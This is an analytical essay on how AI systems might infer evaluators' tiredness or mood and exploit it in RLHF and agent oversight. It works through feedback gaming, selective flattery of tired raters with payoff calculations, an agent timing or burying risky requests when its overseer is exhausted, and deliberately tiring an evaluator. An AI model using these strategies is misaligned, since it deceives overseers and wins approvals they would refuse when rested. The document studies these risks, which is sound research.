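# Risks of AI systems modeling their evaluators' emotional states during oversight

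## Who evaluates AI systems, and what a model can learn about them

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge them. Some of these people compare a model's answers, and their choices become training data. Others press a thumbs-up button, or decide whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software) may take its next step. An evaluator is anyone whose rating, review or approval of a model's work helps to train it or decide what it may do. Evaluators' work is part of oversight, which covers all the ways people check, correct, approve or stop what an AI system does. Evaluators get tired, rushed and unsure, and it often shows in what they type. A model that picks up these signs could, in principle, learn to shape or time its answers so that they pass when the evaluator is least able to object.

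An engineer might be in the tenth hour of a shift, supervising a coding agent that asks permission before each command. At four in the afternoon she answered a request in two full sentences and wanted a trial run first. By eight she was typing "fine, go ahead", and at eleven she typed "ok", then "k", then "yse". The agent's next request would delete a column from a customer database. The text the agent works from still contains all her replies in order, and they get shorter as the shift goes on.

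The engineer is invented, but her habits are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The agent did nothing to exploit this decline. Tiredness may not be the whole cause, since repetition can make people less careful even before they are tired, an effect called habituation.

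Evaluator state means an evaluator's temporary condition while judging, such as stress, fatigue, mood or confidence. It excludes lasting traits, such as a cautious temperament or ten years of database experience. Fatigue and confidence are not strictly emotions, since fatigue isn't about anything in the way anger and worry are, and confidence is closer to an estimate of one's own reliability. They are included because they show through the same signs as emotions and can also change how carefully a person checks something before approving it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) defines a rater's state as an internal condition that includes "affect, attention, and regulation", and fatigue reduces attention. *It's Up to Interpretation* applies the same idea to reading, where one person may receive the same text differently in different moods. Its studies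 used language models as annotators, so they illustrate the idea but don't establish it for humans.

### How a verdict becomes training

The best-known way that evaluators' judgments shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model on good examples until it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by how well people would like it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People's preferences, and any effect that tiredness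 or bad temper had on them, influence this last step through the reward model, so no human needs to be present.

The training algorithm reinforces high-scoring answers regardless of how they got their scores. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback gaming, in which a model gets good feedback by influencing the person who gives it instead of by doing better work. The model doesn't need to plan this. If a certain phrasing happens to win approval from tired people, training can make that phrasing more common.

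### Four settings

In the classic arrangement, a paid annotator compares two answers that the model has already written to someone else's prompt. The model had no information about the annotator when it wrote them, so it can learn only the tricks that work on average across all annotators, as Williams and colleagues point out. In this respect, anonymous rating is close to a state-blind design, an oversight arrangement that keeps signs of the evaluator's condition from reaching the model. Widespread fatigue among annotators might still skew the reward overall, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but seldom record breaks, workload or time on task, let alone how the rater felt.

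In some setups, the person who rates the model's answers also talks to it. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers to it. An early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces had the annotator hold a conversation and pick between two candidate replies. Williams and colleagues single out this setup as the main exception to annotator anonymity, since the conversation leaks information that a model could use to tailor its tactics. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who wrote a prompt should rate the answers at all. The worry is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. But separating the two jobs makes long conversations impractical to collect, because they have to continue in real time and would have to wait for somebody else's rating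 after every reply.

Ordinary users also evaluate models, mostly with a thumbs up or thumbs down. This feedback is free for the company and comes from the person the model has been talking to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal based on thumbs data among the likely causes. User feedback, the company wrote, "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update included several other changes, so the episode cannot show how much the thumbs data contributed, and it does not show that the model responded to anyone's passing emotional state.

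The engineer decides whether to approve an agent's actions. An approved command runs immediately, and developers may later count the approval as a success when they train the next version. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who must police the agent while pursuing their own goals, and who develop "approval fatigue", clicking through prompts they have stopped reading. They argue that a tired overseer may accept any rationale that reads fluently, and that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. Their position paper reports no experiment in which an agent did this.

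People are approving fewer actions one by one than before. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have sent each action through an automated check by default, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code still returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

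### The cues

A state cue is anything the model receives that carries information about evaluator state. State inference means estimating a person's state from such cues, whether or not the model puts the estimate into words. People who converse in free text can't avoid including some cues in their messages. The model receives other cues only if a developer passes them on.

| Setting | Cues in the messages | Cues that need extra plumbing |
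|---|---|---|
| Anonymous rating of answer pairs | None | None, since the answers already exist |
| Rating by someone chatting with the model | Wording, message length, typing errors | Reply times, hour of day, voice, video |
| Thumbs up or down from users | Wording, message length, typing errors | Reply times, hour of day, stored memory, voice, video |
| Approval of an agent's actions | Wording, typing errors, the run of approvals and refusals | Reply times, hour of day, stored memory, voice, video |

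Wording and typing errors are the easiest cues for a model to pick up, but they are ambiguous. An evaluator might reply "k" because they are exhausted, because they trust the model, or because they are holding a phone in one hand. Researchers would need to measure how often models guess correctly.

A language model cannot directly perceive how long an evaluator takes to reply, though a human colleague could learn a lot from those pauses. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model waiting for input as being in "temporal isolation". *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool. That task concerned stale information, not fatigue, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that a model can't detect an evaluator's hesitation unless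 the text it receives includes the time. A developer can add a timestamp to each message, and an agent with access to a command line can read the clock.

There is a documented case of a model receiving the user's local hour. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the profile that its memory feature was giving the model at the start of each chat. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reports that the profile included his local hour (6), his device, his average message length (3,957) and a tally that graded 25% of his recent messages as good "interaction quality" and 7% as bad. These details come from the model's own printout, which contains at least one impossible figure (he had been active on two days out of the last one), and ChatGPT may work differently now. An average message length gives a model a baseline for interpreting terse replies,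 which reveal more about a person who normally writes at length.

Stored memory tends to tell a model much more about what kind of person a user is than about the user's current mood. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. In 96% of cases the researchers found no explicit request to save anything, though they searched for trigger words such as "remember" and could have missed subtler requests. Of the 52% of entries that had psychological content, 73% recorded desires and only 14% emotions. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

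Voice and video would carry far more emotional information, through pace, pitch, sighs and facial expressions. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* lists facial expression, behaviour and people's own testimony as the everyday evidence for emotion, to which devices can add bodily measures such as skin conductivity. The rating interfaces that Lambert describes consist of text, images and buttons, so voice and video matter more when people talk to spoken assistants than when paid raters judge answers.

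### Five links

For the engineer's tiredness to become a safety problem, five things have to hold together.

1. State cues reach the model.
2. The model can infer the evaluator's state from them.
3. That state changes the evaluator's verdicts.
4. The model's answers, or their timing, vary with the state.
5. They vary in the direction that wins approval the work has not earned.

Approval is unearned in this sense if the same engineer would have refused the same request when rested. An agent can adapt to an engineer's tiredness even if no one can identify anything inside the model that represents "tired". For example, it may have learned to give less detail about the risks after the engineer replies "k".

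Most evidence is relevant to only one or two of these links and should not be counted as evidence for the others. Willison's printout shows cues reaching a model. The verdicts of Anthropic's testers became more lenient over a session, whatever the cause, with an agent that did not adapt to them. When a model softens its tone for a stressed user, its answers vary with the user's emotional state, but this does not show whether the model benefits from the change. Many experiments in this area use ordinary users or simulated raters, and their results apply to evaluators only to the extent that the model sees similar cues and the verdict has similar consequences.

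### Tact, sycophancy and manipulation

The fifth link is the hardest to judge from outside, because adapting to a tired person is often good manners. Suppose the engineer types "are we good? need to get home" near midnight. The tests pass, but the agent has not checked whether the billing system still uses the column it is about to delete.

A tactful agent might tell a tired reviewer, "Almost. This deletes a column that billing may still use, and I haven't checked. It can safely wait until morning." The reply is short because she is tired, but it includes the one fact that could make her refuse. A sycophantic agent replies that everything is fine and that her design has held up beautifully. It gives her the yes she wanted, and might have done so even if she were rested. A manipulative agent tells her that she has put in a huge day, that all tests pass, and that one last click will let her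 go. All of this is true, but the deletion is the ninth of twelve commands in the batch she is approving. The manipulation works because she is too tired to read that far.

Manipulation here means influence, usually hidden, that exploits a person's weakness instead of giving them reasons. Farina, drawing on the philosopher Michael Klenk, distinguishes it from ordinary influence because the person has no access to the reasons behind the other's behaviour. Manipulation doesn't require intent, since carelessness can produce the same injustice. The account therefore suits a trained model, where nobody may have meant the ninth line to go unread. The sycophantic and manipulative replies can both be feedback gaming, but the tactful reply is not, even if the evaluator also clicks "approve" after checking the column in the morning.

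A change of tone is therefore weak evidence of anything sinister. To illustrate what RLHF does, Lambert gives two replies to a user panicking about a presentation, one brusque and one warm, and treats such warmth as a normal product of the method. Changes in length are harder to judge, because a shorter answer has to leave something out and a tired reader is the least likely to ask what is missing.

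### Recognising a test is something else

Researchers also study whether models can tell a staged test from real use. This is separate from state inference, which concerns a person rather than the situation, and either can occur without the other. A model whose answer will go to anonymous raters may expect to be graded without knowing who will grade it. The engineer's agent has no test to recognise, because the database is real and she is openly supervising.

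Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. A more realistic test scenario would still leave typing errors in the engineer's messages. Limiting her replies to yes or no would remove those errors, but the model could still recognize a staged scenario. A model with both abilities that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would pass a staged check for exploiting tired evaluators, and could still exploit them during real work.

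## Why training could reward adapting to an evaluator's state

If tiredness pushes evaluators' verdicts in a consistent direction, training will push the model the same way, even if no sign of the tiredness reaches it. If such signs do reach the model, training can also teach it to treat tired evaluators differently from alert ones.

### When the evaluator's state is hidden

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning choices between pairs into scores. It gives every answer a score and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring answer more reliably as the difference in scores grows. Their version lets the scores depend on the state of the person choosing:

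pₛ(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s) )

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and s is the evaluator's state at the time. An evaluator in state s implicitly gives answer y the score r(x, y | s) and prefers y to y′ with probability pₛ. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal.

The reward model is trained on choices from people in many different states, without s as an input. It learns one score per answer, fitted to the average of pₛ over that mix of states. This average is close to what alert people prefer if nearly all of them were alert, but if many were under strain, it may not match anyone's preferences at any particular moment.

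The effect is easier to size with only two states. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained evaluator prefers y, f the fraction of labels that come from people under strain, and δ the amount by which strain shifts the probability. The shift can differ between prompts. It might be zero for a question about irregular verbs and large for one about a bereavement. The average preference, p̄, is then

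p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 20% of labels come from people under strain (f = 0.20), and strain raises the probability of preferring one answer by 0.15 (δ = 0.15). If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched (p₀ = 0.50), the overall probability of preferring that answer rises to 0.53. A reward model that reproduces this split scores that answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, instead of scoring the two equally.

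The last step of RLHF can magnify this small gap. The algorithm maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A change of Δr in the reward gap therefore multiplies the odds of y against y′ by exp(Δr/λ). The values of λ below are only examples.

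| Penalty strength λ | Odds of y multiply by | Share of y, if both answers started equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

At λ = 1, the model reproduces the evaluators' split. With a weaker penalty, a slight preference among the evaluators becomes a strong tendency in the model.

All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their values illustrative and have not measured δ. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material and high quotas with little support. Such strain could affect preference data if people move between that work and comparing answers, or if the prompts for those answers concern violence or self-harm. They predict that strained evaluators will favour answers that sympathise at once, validate without conditions and are slow to turn to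 advice. A company with records of individual evaluators could check whether this preference grows with exposure to such material. Stable preferences over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

Errors like these average out over a large dataset if they are independent and as likely to point one way as the other. A consistent shift remains, because collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of 0.53. When evaluators share working conditions, the correlation between their verdicts doesn't enlarge the shift, but it makes any estimate of it less certain. For example, if 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Testing the reward model on fresh labels from the same workforce wouldn't expose the problem,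 since those labels would contain the same shift.

A better objection is that tiredness may just make people careless. Suppose a fifth of evaluators are tired and choose between two answers at random, while the rest prefer the better answer 70% of the time. The average falls to 66% and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. The training signal is weaker but still favours the better answer. Tiredness would teach a model to flatter only if it made evaluators more likely to choose flattering answers, and whether it does is an empirical question.

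The claim that optimisation magnifies a bias has firmer support. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that idealised RLHF makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(βr) among the starting model's answers, where their β is 1/λ. Under light optimisation, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with a user's mistake earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. This may not happen even if most evaluators lean towards agreement, because a few pairs in which people overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. A starting model that almost never agrees with the mistake will change little.

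Shapira and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and had public reward models score both agreeing and correcting answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several generated answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment supports the mechanism but did not test whether mood or fatigue can trigger it.

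A model that learns only from this averaged signal may become more soothing to tired and alert people equally, so comparing its answers to the two groups would show no difference.

### When state cues reach the model

A model that can pick up cues about an evaluator's state can flatter only the people on whom flattery works. Suppose evaluators are tired 20% of the time and approve an honest answer 70% of the time, whether tired or alert. They approve a flattering answer 85% of the time when tired, but only 50% of the time when alert, because alert evaluators tend to see through it.

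| Strategy | Approval when alert | Approval when tired | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always flattering | 50% | 85% | 57% |
| Flattering only the tired | 70% | 85% | 73% |

Honesty earns the most approval when the model can't tell which evaluators are tired, but when it can, flattering only the tired ones earns three points more than honesty. The evaluators have the same weaknesses in both cases, so the incentive to flatter comes entirely from the cues that reveal who is tired.

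Real cues are often misleading. Let q be the probability that a cue points to the right state, whichever state that is. The selective strategy now earns

0.8 × [0.70q + 0.50(1 − q)] + 0.2 × [0.85q + 0.70(1 − q)] = 0.54 + 0.19q

This exceeds the 0.70 from honest answers only if q is above about 84%. The threshold is high because alert evaluators outnumber tired ones four to one, so most mistakes consist of flattering an alert one, who will object.

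The threshold depends a lot on how strongly alert people object. If they approve flattery 65% of the time instead of 50%, a mistaken attempt lowers approval by five points instead of twenty. The selective strategy then earns 0.66 + 0.07q, and the threshold falls to about 57%, which is not much better than guessing. Subtle flattery therefore requires less accurate inference of the evaluator's state than crude flattery does. The same is true of leaving out an awkward detail, if alert evaluators seldom notice the omission.

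A model could also ignore weak cues and act only on strong ones. In the original example, flattery gains 15 points with a tired evaluator and loses 20 with an alert one, so it raises expected approval whenever the chance that the evaluator is tired exceeds four in seven. If one-letter replies appear in 30% of tired sessions and 3% of alert ones, they miss most tired evaluators, but about 71% of the people who send them are tired, so flattering those people increases expected approval. The gain is only about 0.4 points of overall approval, and training might never pick it out from the noise. Still, a model can be poor at recognising tiredness in general and have an incentive to exploit the obvious cases.

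The example assumes that tired people judge honest answers just as alert people do. If tired people instead stopped reading and approved 85% of answers regardless of content, flattery would gain nothing over honesty. But a model would still have a reason to cut corners with them and to bring them requests that an alert evaluator would refuse.

Cues can have the same effect through the reward model, without a live evaluator. When people rate answers to their own prompts, their typing errors and curt phrasing become part of x. The reward model can then learn to score answers differently when the writer seems tired. If the earlier shift of 0.15 applies and tired people provide 80% of the labels on sloppily typed prompts, the preference on those prompts moves from 0.50 to 0.62 and the reward gap grows to 0.49, about four times as large as before. If somebody else rates the answers, the typing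 errors reflect the prompt writer's tiredness rather than the rater's.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief may put it into the prompt and then prefer the answer that shares it. Their explanation concerns beliefs rather than mood, but the risky arrangement is the same.

### Choosing when to ask

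An agent that needs permission may be able to choose when to ask for it. Suppose an alert evaluator would approve a certain request with probability a, a tired one would approve it with the higher probability b, and waiting reduces the agent's reward by c, for instance because training penalises slow work. If approval earns a reward of 1, the agent gains on average by waiting whenever b − a is greater than c. Among Anthropic's testers, the share who blocked the dangerous command fell by about twelve percentage points over a long session. An agent facing similar people would gain by waiting if c were less than about 0.12.

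The agent could change only the timing of a request and leave its content accurate and complete. Someone who read the requests one at a time would find nothing wrong with them, and the pattern would show only in a comparison of which requests arrive when. The agent doesn't need a clock, because it can roughly estimate how long the evaluator has been working from the approvals already in its context. It could ask about ten trivial commands before a serious one, or leave the riskiest step to the end of a batch. That order can also have an innocent explanation, since developers usually build and test software before deploying it. A run of risky requests late in the evening is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to delay them.

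Whether an agent can learn to wait depends partly on its horizon, which is how far ahead training counts the consequences of an action. If training counts only the reward from the next step, the agent never gets credit for an approval that comes an hour later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives slow strategies time to work. In their toy example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it at minus 100 points, but it converts him, and he gives each later one plus 100. The system's total reward is therefore zero after the second theory and positive from the third.

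A longer training horizon can also discourage bad influence. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so in another of the paper's examples the short-sighted system chooses it and the far-sighted one doesn't. Likewise, an engineer who finds the billing system broken in the morning will probably read the next request more carefully. If training counts what happens that morning, the agent would learn not to exploit her late at night. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence people. Even the shortest horizon leaves an incentive to flatter someone who is already tired, because the approval comes immediately.

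### Influencing the source of feedback

An agent could wait for an evaluator to tire, or it could tire her itself. Most of the formal theory is about the second case, in which the agent changes the evaluator's state. Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Fatigue fits this definition. Many systems that learn from live feedback in effect maximise a sum of rewards, each of which depends on the person's state at that step, θₜ. A system can raise this sum by acting when θₜ is favourable or by making θₜ more favourable.

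Only the second counts as influence under the paper's formal definition, which compares how a person's state changes with how it would have changed if the system had done nothing. The paper proves a result for a simple case with two states and an irreversible switch from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could without it, then the best strategy over a long enough horizon always includes the switch. The theorem doesn't apply directly to fatigue, because sleep reverses it, but an agent could still gain reward by tiring someone within a single shift.

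The paper also considers which judgment should count when a person's judgments differ between states. After his conversion, Bob sincerely wants conspiracy theories, and the mathematics can't show whether his old or new preferences are right. All eight ways it examines of settling such conflicts are flawed, because each either leaves room for harmful influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. Tiredness is usually an easier case, as most people would want their rested judgment to override choices they made while tired. Anxiety is less clear, because an anxious evaluator may have noticed a danger that a calm one would miss.

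Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to map these incentives. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. To find such goals, they draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for paths that lead from the agent's action to its reward. For a tired evaluator, the path would run as follows:

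agent's requests → evaluator's state → evaluator's verdict → agent's reward

Because the path is unbroken, tiring the evaluator may be an instrumental goal. The diagram can't confirm this, since any of these arrows might represent a negligible effect. It could only rule the goal out, if the path were missing. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's interference with the human feedback that shapes its reward.

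The diagrams use another kind of arrow to show what information the agent has when it acts. A state cue is drawn as one of these arrows, from the evaluator's state to the agent's next decision. Hiding the cue removes that arrow and prevents the agent from singling out tired people, but the path above remains. An agent that never learns how anyone feels could still discover that serious requests do better, on average, after forty trivial ones. In anonymous rating followed by ordinary RLHF, this path is missing too, because during training the model's answers go to a reward model, which doesn't get tired.

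Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy that makes the reward independent of the agent's influence. The agent would pursue the goals its evaluator would have given it if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless course of action. In the engineer's case, that could mean judging the deletion by what she would have decided without the forty trivial requests beforehand. This approach can require a lot of computation, and it depends on predicting decisions the evaluator never made.

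### Learning without a plan

A model could learn any of these strategies without intending anything. Its answers vary partly by chance during training. If short, soothing answers happen to win more approval after a user types "k", each round of training makes them slightly more likely after the next "k", until the model gives them routinely. Everitt and colleagues leave open how much reasoning an agent would need to act on such incentives, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that "competence often precedes comprehension".

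Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive exists when a behaviour would increase the reward a system gets in training. The system may still fail to act on the incentive because it had too little data or training, or because it settled into a decent strategy and never found the better one. They think RLHF without safeguards probably creates an incentive to win evaluators' approval by any means available. A possible example is the authoritative tone language models often take when wrong, which may have fooled the people who rated them. In later experiments, models learned exploitative strategies during training, though with simulated users.

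### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers disagree about whether a habit learned this way could count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) quotes several definitions that require intention. Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, Jason Hanna as the intentional use of non-rational influence, and Gregory Whitfield as an intentional attempt that hides the manipulator's aims. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) attributes a similar requirement to Robert Noggle. On these views, a model that soothes tired people out of habit isn't manipulating them unless something in it amounts to an intention.

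*Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Michael Klenk, defends the opposite view. Klenk holds that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person, and people can be negligent without meaning to be. Farina, who relies on Klenk's work, adds that believing manipulation must be intentional can make matters worse. In Marcia Baron's intermediate view, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate. Her account is a fair description of a system trained to win approval with no check on how it does so.

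The argument for requiring intent is that a definition of manipulation without it might include accidents. A system exploring at random could once hit on a harmful, hidden tactic that training happens to reward, and it would be odd to call this manipulation. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem but note that there is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system. Under their working definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One kind of test they suggest is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. For example, if evaluators became stricter late at night, an agent that had been saving its risky requests for that time should start to make them earlier.

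The possibility of accidents is a weak reason to require intent, though. A habit that training strengthened because it won approval is not an accident, even if the system never planned it. One can tell them apart by asking whether the behaviour recurs because it succeeds. The evaluator's loss is also the same whether or not the system planned the behaviour. The Encyclopedia describes Michael Cholbi's idea that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. This fits the evaluator well, since she can be fully informed and still approve something she would normally refuse.

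How investigators define manipulation affects where they look for it. If manipulation requires a plan, they would naturally search the model's reasoning. A learned habit might leave no trace there, so they would have to look at how answers and verdicts vary with the evaluator's state.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if neither the company that provides the system nor the one that uses it meant any harm, unless the result was incidental and they had taken suitable precautions. The technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A hasty approval of a harmless command would not qualify. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people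 covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, so it does not protect an engineer who is merely exhausted. The ban on manipulative techniques might protect her, because the guidelines include techniques that exploit "situational factors".

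## How accurately a person's state can be inferred

A model that flatters only tired evaluators has to identify them first. It's hard to say how often it would succeed, because nobody can observe another person's tiredness directly. Researchers check a model's guess against something they can record, such as the person's own report, observers' judgments, a bodily signal such as heart rate, or the person's later behavior. These measures often disagree. An engineer who types "k" at eleven at night may say she feels fine and have a normal pulse, yet look exhausted to a colleague and approve a command she would have refused at four that afternoon.

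Self-reports, heart rate and behaviour are all imperfect measures of a person's state. People misjudge their own states or can't find a word for them. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service chats labelled their own emotions, and outside annotators labelled the same messages. Participants occasionally chose "label not found", but the annotators never did. Heart rate responds to exercise and caffeine as well as to worry. Behaviour is the most relevant measure for oversight, because an evaluator's tiredness does harm only when it changes a verdict, but verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's feelings.

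### Writers' own labels

Most datasets for emotion recognition record what readers thought a writer felt. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked the writers themselves. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who selected every emotion they believed each post expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race and three who differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

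The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two sets of labels agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Without the correction for chance, anyone would look accurate on rare emotions. If one post in ten expresses nervousness, a reader who never ticks "nervousness" is right 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. For both people and models, kappa with the post writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions, which is low to fair agreement.

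| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 (combines both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models beat the human readers on most emotions, though people similar to the author did as well or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models' advantage was entirely in recall, the share of the author's emotions that a reader identified. Their precision, the share of a reader's labels that the author had also chosen, was no better than that of people similar to the author. On average across emotions, about six in ten of the models' labels were ones the author had not chosen. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

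Everyone did well on posts that named the feeling, with words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts that didn't, such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many authors also ticked "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional to others. An evaluator might type "I'm exhausted, just do it", but most messages to a coding agent probably don't state the writer's feelings so directly.

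These results apply only loosely to evaluators. The posters labelled what their own posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them, and the list of emotions did not include tiredness or stress. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but no reader can recover a feeling that left no trace in the text.

### Voices and faces

A tired person can sound tired while saying something neutral, so voice may reveal some states that words do not. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well models trained on podcast speech labelled by observers could predict speakers' ratings of themselves. The ratings covered valence, from negative to positive, and activation, from calm to excited. The researchers scored agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

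On a set of 273 unscripted monologues, the audio model's estimates of activation had an agreement of 0.48 with observers' ratings but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. The model is not the only reason for the low figure, because the observers' ratings of activation didn't agree with the speakers' either. Most models matched the speakers' ratings better on valence, with an agreement of about 0.3. This suggests that fatigue would be hard to infer from a voice, since it is probably closer to low activation than to a bad mood.

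The models did much better on a set of acted conversations, where agreement reached 0.53 for activation. But those speakers had rated themselves after watching recordings of themselves, so they were partly judging as observers.

Agreement also rose when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally. For the most significant passages, agreement between one language model's estimates of valence and the speakers' own ratings was 0.7 to 0.8. The same model had also classified which passages were significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its classifications for obvious errors, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, because the engineer reveals more about herself when she mentions that she needs to get home than when she discusses a database column.

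The best-known case against reading emotion from faces is a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They argued that people who feel the same emotion move their faces in different ways, that the same movement can accompany different emotions, and that context and culture affect both. A scowl, for example, may mean anger or concentration. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) tested the idea on photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers' judgments of the same face also changed when they knew the scenario.

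Later work has found more information in faces than this suggests. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between the experiences people reported. Barrett's argument still largely holds, because an association across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to one person's face on one occasion. *From seeing to showing* (2026) notes that research has focused more on how people perceive expressions than on how they produce them, so the dispute is likely to continue, though it matters little for evaluators who only type.

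### Getting the same answer twice

A measurement can be reliable, giving the same answer every time, without being valid, because that answer may be wrong. Language models that estimate people's states can fail in both ways. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested only reliability. They gave recordings and transcripts of 15 Polish call-centre conversations, cut into 552 segments, to GPT-4o audio and two versions of Gemini Flash. Each model scored the same segments four times on more than 200 measures of the customer and the conversation.

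For each measure, the researchers estimated what share of the variation in scores came from real differences between segments rather than from the model changing its answer. They called a measure excellent if that share was at least 0.9. Only 31 of 213 measures were excellent in all three models, and the models gave nearly identical values for only nine of those. Simple counts and lengths tended to be stable. Measures of emotion were among the least reliable, averaging 0.50 and 0.45 in the two Gemini models and 0.78 in GPT-4o audio.

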